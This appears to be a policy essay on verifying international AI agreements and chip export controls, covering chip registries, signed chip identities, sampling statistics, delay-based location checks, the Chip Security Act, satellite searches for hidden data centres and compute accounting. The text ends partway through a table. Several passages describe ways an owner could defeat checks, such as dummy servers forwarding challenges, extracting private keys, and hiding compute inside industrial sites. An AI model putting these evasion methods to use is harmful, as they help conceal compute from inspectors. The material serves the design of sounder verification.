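Once owners have declared their chips, somebody has to keep the list current, because owners keep selling, moving and scrapping them. That is the job of a chip registry. Chip designers, server makers and buyers each hold part of the information today, but nobody combines it. A full registry would need roughly these reports:

| Event | Who reports it | What the registry adds |
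| --- | --- | --- |
| Packaging | Packaging plant | Model, serial number and electronic identity |
| Server assembly | Server maker | The server that contains the chip |
| Sale or move | Sender and recipient, separately | New owner, route and date of arrival |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Building, rack and first successful check |
| Repair or replacement | Owner and workshop | Which chip left and which one took its place |
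| Destruction | Inspector who watched it | Date and method |

The sender and the recipient must each report every sale or move, so that a chip stays on the sender's account until the recipient confirms its arrival. If a chip vanishes on the way, the sender has to explain the loss. The registry would also have to check that the recipient is a real company with somewhere to put the chips, because a shell company can also confirm an arrival.

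### An identity inside the silicon

A registry entry is useful only if inspectors can tell which chip it describes. Labels are not enough, because smugglers have allegedly moved genuine labels onto dummy servers. Nvidia puts a digital certificate in each data-centre GPU during manufacture, according to a Vietnamese news report, CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026).

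Such certificates rely on a pair of numbers, a private key kept secret on the chip and a public key held by the registry. To identify a chip, an inspector sends it a random number, and the chip uses its private key to compute a signature for that number. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only a holder of the private key can produce it. The random number is new each time, so an owner can't reuse an old signature.

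A unique key in each chip stops an owner from passing off one chip as another, but it doesn't stop a dishonest manufacturer. A packaging plant could load the same key into two chips, register one and send the other to a secret site. The registry could expose the duplicate only if both chips responded to its checks, and the secret one never would. Inspectors would have to watch the plant load the keys and count the finished chips. The United States would want these inspections for Huawei's chips, and China would want them for Nvidia's for the same reason.

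### Checking a random sample

Inspectors can't visit every chip in a large country, but they can check a random sample, as they would when testing the opening declarations. The number of checks they need is

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − missing share)

Inspectors need 299 checks (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 299) to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip when 1 per cent are missing. A 99 per cent chance takes 459 checks. These numbers are nearly the same whether a country has 100,000 chips or 10 million. But 1 per cent of 10 million is 100,000 chips, far more than a covert project needs.

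The formula assumes that the list of chips is complete, that the owner can't predict or influence the selection, that each check is an independent draw, and that a check always exposes a missing chip. Inspectors can easily break the independence assumption by accident. Suppose they save time by choosing 38 servers and testing all eight chips in each. They have tested 304 chips, but if the missing chips were removed in whole servers, they have made only 38 independent draws, and their chance of finding a missing chip falls from 95 per cent to 32 per cent. They should draw chips one by one from the whole list, even though that means opening almost 300 servers.

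The last assumption fails if dummy chips are substituted for real ones. If a dummy passes inspection half the time, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299. If it always passes, no number of checks is enough. Inspectors should therefore switch on each sampled server and have the chip produce a signature instead of reading the label.

An owner could still fool inspectors who check a chip's signature by building a dummy server that forwards their random number over the internet to the real chip, which signs it at a hidden site. To catch this, inspectors could disconnect the server from outside networks or time the reply. They could also give the chip a large calculation that a cheap substitute couldn't finish quickly enough.

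If the owner learns a day early which chips are in the sample, they can bring those chips back by lorry from wherever they are. Inspectors should therefore name the chips only after arriving at the site, and should visit related sites on the same day.

Sampling stops being practical when few chips are missing. If 16 chips are missing from a stock of a million, inspectors would have to check about 170,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of discovering a missing one. MIRI's draft treaty would allow at most 16 H100s outside a monitored site. To detect so few missing chips, inspectors need a check that is practical to use on every chip.

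### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification can be that cheap. It uses landmark servers, computers whose positions the inspectors know and whose clocks they trust. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The distance between them is then at most

signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km. Microwave links carry signals at almost 300,000 km per second, so inspectors who think an owner might use one should raise the limit to 1,500 km.

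The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables bend, network equipment adds delay and the chip takes time to compute its signature. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. This suits export controls, because the owner has to show that the chip is near a permitted place. If inspectors use several landmark servers, they can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

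How well this works depends on geography. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away. A chip that replies to a Singapore server within 13 ms therefore can't be in mainland China, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so ruling out China there would require a reply in less than 1 ms, which ordinary network delays could easily exceed.

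Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The method therefore can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. This is a modest problem for enforcing export controls, which mainly requires knowing whether a chip has reached China. It is a serious problem for verifying an AI agreement, because a government could hide chips from inspectors within its own territory, a few kilometres from the declared site.

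Inspectors could get around this by putting a landmark server inside each declared building. A round trip of 10 microseconds at fibre speed would show that the chip is within 1 km of the server, about thirty times more precise than the Georgetown estimate. The chip would have to answer with almost no computing delay, for example by sending a few bits prepared in advance and signing them afterwards. Inspectors would also need access to the building, which gives up one of the method's advantages.

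The other weak point is the private key, whose protection Scher and Thiergart call the main security problem for location checks on chips. If an owner extracts the key, an ordinary computer next to the landmark server can sign for a chip thousands of kilometres away. Forwarding the server's request to the distant chip wouldn't work, because the extra distance would cause a detectable delay. Extracting a key from well-protected silicon takes expensive equipment and may destroy the chip, so smugglers probably couldn't afford to do it for every chip. A government might be able to, and it would gain most from a flaw that exposed the keys of a whole production run. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before inspectors can rely on this method.

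### Chips in boxes and warehouses

A chip that is switched off can't respond to a delay check. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar (2026) warns that delay checks reveal little about chips in shipping and storage. This is the method's biggest gap for anyone looking for a stockpile. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about a fifth of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running, and none of it would have responded.

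A smuggled chip can also run perfectly well without ever contacting a landmark server, so location verification can't find hidden chips. It can only show that a registered chip has stopped confirming its location. For that to work, the chip must be registered before anyone switches it on, and its owner must face consequences if it stops responding. For example, an installed chip might have to respond once a week, and an owner who missed the deadline would have to explain why or accept a visit.

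Many chips would stop reporting for innocent reasons. If 1 per cent of a million registered chips were off for repairs or lacked a connection, inspectors would have 10,000 to investigate, and the 80 that a covert project needs for a year-long run of 10^24 FLOP could easily be among them. Recording when each chip stops reporting would help, since a faulty chip normally starts reporting again or goes to a workshop. Stored chips need a different rule. Owners could be required to keep them in registered warehouses, in sealed crates that inspectors count, with a limit on how long a chip may stay there.

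Other methods cover some of these gaps:

| Method | Does it work on a chip that is off? | What it shows | How an owner could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal delay | No | A running chip is within some distance of a landmark server | Extract the private key |
| Tracking device in a shipment | Yes, while the battery lasts | The route of the box or server | Remove the device or take out the chips |
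| Live video | Partly | What is in the racks at that moment | Stage the scene or fake the video |
| Site visit | Yes, and inspectors can switch the chip on | Which chips are there that day | Use substitutes or move chips afterwards |

Tracking devices are most useful between factory and data centre, where delay checks don't work. American officials have reportedly hidden them in suspicious shipments. An agreement could instead require visible ones, fixed to each container's seal so that removing the device breaks the seal. But the tracker is attached to the container rather than the chips, so thieves who open the container from the other side can take the chips and leave the tracker behind.

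Inspecting a site by video costs less than visiting it. In the better version that Avellar describes, an auditor directs the camera live during a walk through the site. This prevents the owner from sending an old recording, but Avellar warns that the owner could still stage the scene or generate the video with AI. An auditor could make faking harder by asking to see a particular server and requiring a signature from its chip during the call. Avellar considers site visits effective but too expensive to be routine, and suggests using delay checks on all chips and sending people when something looks wrong. This is sensible for running chips, but inspectors would have to start with a visit if the chips are in storage.

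### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A program on each server reads data from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. CafeF reports that the data include power use, temperature, hardware status, configuration and network delay, and that the whole package is signed with the chip's certificate. The signature shows which chip sent the data and that nobody altered them afterwards, but not that the program on the owner's server measured the delay correctly. A landmark server should therefore measure the delay instead.

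On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. It also promised to continue its own site checks after delivery. Voltgrid News found no start date, list of covered chips or penalty for refusing. Nvidia hasn't said whether BIS will see the data outside audits.

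The requirement targets the right kind of buyer, since Megaspeed and OBON, which together account for most of the chips in known diversion cases, both presented themselves as cloud companies. It probably doesn't cover universities, government buyers, or small shell companies that buy from resellers. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. By Jensen Huang's count, Nvidia had sold about 7 million chips of its two most recent generations by October 2025, so the tool covers at most about 2 per cent of them.

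### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to show that advanced AI chips have not gone to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which describes the Supermicro indictments a week earlier as decisive.

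Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, with the final text due within days. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The package also includes a softened version of the MATCH Act. ASML and other suppliers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would no longer face an outright ban, so some foreign engineers may still be able to notice when a machine moves.

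In June, Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered the most detailed recent version of the Chip Security Act, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House defence bill. It gives the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to put them into force. If the president signs this version in December 2026, the first requirement might not apply to exporters until December 2027. Commerce would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to impose them.

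Exporters would not necessarily have to track chips electronically. Huizenga's text lets Commerce accept regular audits at the buyer's site, statements from American companies that all their chips are accounted for, replies to landmark servers, or other methods that give "significant confidence". Eastland quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary that every chip leaving the country should be "tagged", which is stronger than the June text. That text also doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, physical changes to the hardware, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area.

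Huizenga's text would also allow Commerce to create something close to a registry. The department could keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record should be compulsory because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. That is right, but the Act doesn't apply to chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity. China would be very unlikely to accept a registry that left those chips out.

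Rehman also objects that the Act refers to "periodic" audits when inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The concern is justified, although nothing in the text stops Commerce from requiring surprise visits. A less noticeable change to the reporting duty could matter more. The March version, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce's final rule to make companies report any chip whose location they couldn't confirm. Huizenga's June version says the rule "may" include this duty. Without it, an exporter could learn that thousands of chips had stopped responding and have no duty under the rule to tell anyone. If the final text leaves the choice to Commerce, the department should make these reports compulsory.

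### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff told him in private talks that of course the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The November announcement is better evidence against the association's claims, since the tool runs on 100,000 chips.

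Cost is a weak objection too. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of thirty H100s. That excludes the cost of inspectors to follow up on suspicious results. The system also wouldn't protect against a government that can extract private keys, so the industry's doubts remain reasonable for that kind of opponent.

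Privacy is a more serious concern. A registry would list the address of almost every large AI data centre, which would be useful to thieves and foreign militaries. Scher and Thiergart reply that a location check can reveal only a chip's general area and doesn't require anyone to enter the building. Fleet Intelligence also collects power and temperature readings, which show how heavily the owner is using the chips. A tool designed for inspectors should send only the chip's identity, the signed reply and the timing. The full registry could stay with a small body that answers specific questions, such as whether a given chip is at its registered location.

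Any program that reports to the outside also gives hackers another way in. Nvidia has published the code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so customers can check that part of the system themselves, but they still have to trust Nvidia's cloud service and the code inside the chip. TecnoAndroid says the program can read data but not change anything. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce doesn't have to require mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity, and it must give priority to reducing security risks when it develops stronger mechanisms. The text neither calls for kill switches nor forbids them. Without a kill switch, a hacker who broke into the system might learn where chips are but shouldn't be able to shut them down.

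Foreign buyers may not believe such assurances. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia responded to the idea of putting trackers in its hardware by saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. If buyers think American chips spy on them, some will choose Huawei's, which would be outside any American registry. Huizenga's text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage against foreign chips.

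The main reply is that tracking could make American chips easier to buy. The findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggest that tracking could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. So far the United States has tightened its rules first, and November's licence requirements led Nvidia to stop shipments to four countries in Southeast Asia. Buyers there might now accept tracking if it restarted deliveries. Washington could make the offer more convincing by promising faster licences to any buyer whose chips keep responding to location checks.

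Older chips are the hardest to check. Fleet Intelligence supports the H100 and H200, but TecnoAndroid reports that its cryptographic identity check works only on the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s outside China. Owners of A100s, which are older still, can't use the tool. Huizenga's text would require security mechanisms only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a chip that stays with its current foreign owner might never get them.

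Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor beside existing chips to prove their location. Inspectors would have to attach it to the board so that removing it would leave a trace. Otherwise, the owner could move the chip and leave the processor behind. Doing this for millions of chips would be a lot of work, and owners will retire many of them by about 2030. For most existing chips, sealed servers and surprise visits are more realistic.

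## Searching for sites that house unregistered chips

To find unregistered chips, a searcher has to look for the places where they run. The chips need a lot of power and turn nearly all of it into heat, which their owner has to remove. A site with 10,000 H100s draws 10 to 15 megawatts day and night, about as much as 10,000 American homes.

### What shows from above

To distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories in satellite images, Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment usually appears as rows of boxes with fans on top, either on the roof or beside the building. In China and some hot countries, the substation is often inside its own building, so the analyst may see only the cables.

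Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of about 10 metres, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Identifying equipment requires a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026). Such images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, covering China once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, and the largest powers have their own satellites, but someone would still have to judge which of millions of buildings might house chips.

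Analysts usually start from a tip. Epoch AI's researchers read in the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, searched Madison County for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

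A covert site would have no press coverage and might not resemble any known design. The Federation of American Scientists study, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's project, concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look too ordinary to stand out. Some don't look like data centres, such as the part of Meta's Ohio site that consists of weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

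Images are much better for checking what an owner says about a known site. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structure of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, was complete. The Federation of American Scientists study found that an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, where the company was allowed 15.

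Permits often provide details that images don't show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and their capacity. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup capacity. A government hiding its own project would not publish these documents.

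### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity in two stages. It first identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units, and measures their size and fans. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, it has worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. This gives the site's IT power, meaning the electricity that its computing equipment can use:

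IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The second stage converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Here the two overheads cover the other parts of each server and the equipment outside the servers, such as network switches.

One building at a Google data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives them a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit states how much water the towers can handle, which converts to 212 megawatts of cooling.

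Most estimates are less accurate than that. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI could compare its results with another estimate, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

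Misidentifying the type of cooling causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Comparing several sources helps catch such mistakes. For each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147.

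A site's computing capacity depends on the type of chip as well as the power. At the rated power of Nvidia's own servers, 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 69,000 H100s or about 49,000 B200s, and that many B200s are equivalent to some 120,000 H100s. The cooling equipment outside would look the same in both cases. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the owner's known purchases and the date the site opened, but a searcher who has just found an undeclared site would not know who owns it or what the owner has bought.

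### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how well such searches work in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI counted three buildings as running and expected a fourth to open in December. It left out one zone of the campus because that zone had too little cooling for AI work.

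Epoch AI could tell from satellite images roughly when each building started operating. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so turning fan blades leave coloured smears. In early March 2026, a crane stood over Building 4 and no water vapour was visible above its cooling towers. By 12 May, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* (2026) reports that the estimate corresponds to about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI compared the 286 megawatts implied by the cooling equipment on all four buildings with the capacity of the substation, 304 megawatts, and the backup generators, 230 megawatts. These figures agree well for an outside estimate.

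All three figures measure what the buildings could support, not how full they are. Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger area. If Huawei had filled every rack, the three running buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e. Satellite images would not reveal the extra 26,000, which could complete three year-long training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

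Horinger was also never hidden. Construction began with an official ceremony in October 2023, and Huawei itself publicised the project. Epoch AI's work on it is evidence that analysts can measure a large Chinese site once they know where it is.

Satellite images can show that a site is running, since moving fans and vapour are visible from space, but they don't reveal how much power it is using. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* (2026) disputes this, arguing that satellites can't tell whether a facility is drawing power. SynMax, which sells monitoring by drone, flew over a 100-megawatt hall in Oklahoma in July 2026 and found it running at least two weeks before its reported start date. Drones get a closer look than satellites, but they need access to the airspace, which a government hiding a site would refuse.

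### How much of the world's capacity analysts have located

The 15 per cent coverage figure that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for Epoch AI's database is out of date. 404 Media dates the figure to November 2025, when Epoch AI had just published the database. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 per cent of operating AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It then listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

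The database's coverage has tripled, but the amount of computing at unknown locations has probably not fallen. At the end of 2025, about 17 million H100e were at sites outside the database. Companies had sold roughly 32 million H100e by mid-2026, and most of those chips should be running by now. If 54 per cent of them are at sites outside the database, the amount outside it is still about 17 million. Epoch AI's interval implies a range of 7 to 22 million.

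These figures understate what a determined search could find. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together make up a significant share of the total. It also can't demand electricity records or send inspectors, as a government could.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is much more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most would be in data centres too big to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through customer records. But 1.5 per cent of 32 million H100e is 480,000, enough for six training runs of 10^27 FLOP, each lasting a year. Customer records also don't show where diverted chips went, and those chips are the most likely to be missing.

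### The evidence for a 10-megawatt limit

The best-known figure for the smallest site that satellites can reliably find is 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e. It comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

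Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites were in the sample. If Clymer tested ten large sites and the program found them all, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With a hundred large sites, the lower bound would be 97 per cent. They also don't say how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If it mistook one in a thousand, a search of five million buildings would produce 5,000 false alarms.

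The exact limit is uncertain too. The four sites the program missed were the only ones below 10 megawatts, and none was above 3.2, so it is unclear whether the program would have recognised a 5-megawatt site. Even below 3.2 megawatts, the true success rate could be as high as about 50 per cent, because the sample included only four such sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 H100e figure rests on one analysis of public material, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest site that could be found. Intelligence agencies have sharper images, intercepted communications and informants, and may be able to find considerably smaller sites. But the sites in Clymer's sample were presumably not disguised, so the figure could be too optimistic for a site that somebody is trying to hide.

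The limit also depends on power, which is only loosely related to computing. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the site with the most AI computing capacity in Epoch AI's database, has about 1,180. A 10-megawatt site would therefore hold around 4,800 H100e at Horinger's ratio and 11,800 at Colossus 2's. As chips become more efficient, a site using the same power can hide more computing.

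### Smaller and smaller sites

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of four sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100e. Each size happens to be slightly larger than the stock needed to reach the corresponding training limit in a year.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling visible outside | What looks similar | Limit it could reach in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Long rows of large cooling units | Large cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry | 10^27 FLOP |
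| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Other data centres, factories, large hospitals and universities | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices | 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | 10^24 FLOP |

A site with 100,000 H100e is comparable in size to Horinger, which took almost three years to reach its present capacity. Construction on that scale is hard to miss, but the site's purpose may be less obvious. A cryptocurrency mine would make good cover because, like an AI data centre, it draws steady power and needs a lot of cooling. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

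A site housing 10,000 H100e needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, a little over a quarter of a football pitch. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that cooling towers beside such a small building would reveal it, but the towers' size would stand out more than their presence. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. That is still around 175,000 buildings, because nearly all of the country's 5.9 million or so commercial buildings are below that size. The site's towers would be much bigger than the rooftop units on most of those 175,000.

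Electricity records only partly narrow the search. Data centres draw a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, but chip fabs and other heavy industry also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many in China and many that companies run for themselves. An investigator with a utility's records could check every large, steady power user in a country, but the utility, or the government behind it, would have to cooperate.

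A site as small as 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers, which look like long boxes, instead of cooling towers. About 3 per cent of American commercial buildings, or some 180,000, have central chillers. The number of data centres that draw more than one megawatt is uncertain, but it is lower than the 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 100 kilowatts. Aerial photographs would show more detail, but only of the same ordinary equipment.

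A hundred H100e fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The air-conditioning units outside it would be the same kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, or about 2.5 million. The site would use as much electricity as a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. No outside search could pick out such a site, and the same would be true of each site if a project spread its chips over many small ones.

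### What deliberate concealment changes

These comparisons assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites, aircraft and electricity records to be only partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 H100e, and to fail against one of 10,000. They say they haven't studied concealment in depth. Nobody has published a test in which one team hides a data centre and another looks for it.

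Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. At their rated speed, 20,000 Trainium2 chips equal about 13,000 H100e, which is above the supposed detection limit. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space, but a covert project could spread its chips out in a bigger, more expensive building.

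Owners can also avoid the public electricity grid. In Inner Mongolia, the Chinese company Envision is building an 800-megawatt AI campus with its own wind farms and batteries, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* (2026). Its cooling system lacks the usual central chiller plants. Neither choice is an attempt to hide, and the 420 megawatts of wind turbines are easy to see. But if many ordinary data centres adopt such designs, analysts will learn less from missing chillers or a small grid connection.

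Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records because they consider the two independent. If each method missed half of all sites, the two together would miss only a quarter. This works for sites that are obscure but not disguised. A project that put its chips inside a chemical plant would evade both methods, because the plant already has cooling towers and a large, steady demand for electricity. Investigators would then need to compare the plant's electricity use with its chemical output.

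A data centre's heat is harder to hide than its equipment. A 2,000-square-metre building using 10 megawatts gives off 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre, about five times what it would receive from strong sunlight. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests testing thermal cameras on known data centres and cites HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish features 3.5 metres across. Such a camera might detect hot vents at night on a supposed warehouse. It would be less useful next to a steelworks or power station, and an owner could release some of the heat into a river.

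Ground sensors are the most promising way to detect underground sites. They can pick up vibration and noise from fans and compressors, or radio emissions from the computers, although good mountings for the machines reduce the vibration. Somebody has to place the sensors near the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country. Intercepting internet traffic is unlikely to help much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building, and the owner can bring in data on disks.

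### Chips in storage

None of these methods works on chips that are switched off. They use no electricity, give off no heat and need no cooling towers, generators or substation. If each packed eight-chip server takes up a cubic metre, 10,000 H100s would fill about twenty shipping containers, which could be stored in any warehouse or military depot. The Federation of American Scientists study advises that a large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. This helps in a search for data centres, but an analyst who applies it to stockpiles will rule out the buildings most likely to hold them.

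Chips in storage can't train anything, so searchers might detect them when their owner installs them. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from planning to operation, which gives analysts plenty of time to spot it in satellite images. But an owner could prepare the building in advance under another description and leave it empty. For one of the buildings at Horinger, Epoch AI allows three months after construction to install the servers. A project with a stockpile and a suitable building could therefore be running within a few months, and analysts who checked the site once a year might not notice until training was well under way.

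To find the chips earlier, investigators would have to rely on suppliers' records, warehouse searches or informants. They could also look for the building intended to house the chips, which would need cooling and a power supply before the chips arrived. An agreement could require owners to declare any building with data-centre cooling above a certain capacity, even if it held no chips, and to let inspectors visit without notice.

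## Checking how installed chips are used

A registry and surprise visits can show that a chip is in its declared building, but not what it is computing. Owners would therefore have to declare what their chips do as well as where they are.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors at sites with thousands of AI chips would have to confirm that the chips did the declared work, that this work followed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else.

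### Making the work add up

For the check that the chips did nothing else, Baker and colleagues use the term compute accounting. Inspectors measure how much computing a site's chips did and see whether verified work explains nearly all of it. In chip-hours, the account is

available chip-hours − idle chip-hours − chip-hours needed for verified work = unexplained chip-hours

A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors can explain 95 per cent of them, the remaining 4.4 million are equivalent to 500 chips running all year. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could do

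500 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

which is six times MIRI's limit. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to explain 99.2 per cent of the site's chip-hours.

In a country with very many chips, even a small error in the count could hide enough computing power to break the highest proposed ban, which is set at 10^27 FLOP. The United States probably has more than 20 million H100e, so an unexplained 5 per cent would be over a million, enough to do more than ten times that much computation in a year. To use all of them for one project, an owner would have to move data between sites, which is one reason to monitor data traffic as well as chips.

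Baker and colleagues list several signs of hidden work, including declared jobs that run more slowly than they should and chips that use more power than those jobs need. To recognise either sign, inspectors must know how efficiently an honest owner could have run the same job. If an owner's chips reach 42 per cent of their peak speed but the owner reports 40 per cent, this frees 4.8 per cent of the site's capacity for hidden work, almost the whole gap in the example. Power meters are accurate enough to catch a gap of that size, but predicting a job's best speed and power use from its code is an unsolved research problem.

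Claims that chips were idle are easier to check, since an idle H100 uses about a tenth of its full power. Inspectors could also test the memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay, describes a test in which the chips fill their spare memory with random-looking data that takes time to generate, and inspectors ask some of them to return parts of it at once. A chip that answers quickly must be storing the data, which leaves no room for a secret model. The test has to cover nearly all the memory, because a small model of 1 GB would fit in 0.005 per cent of the 19,200 GB in a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each.

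Four methods could supply the evidence for the account:

| Method | What the inspector sees | What stays confidential | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | Signed statements that a chip ran certain code on certain data | The code, data and model | Replacing chips whose security is too weak |
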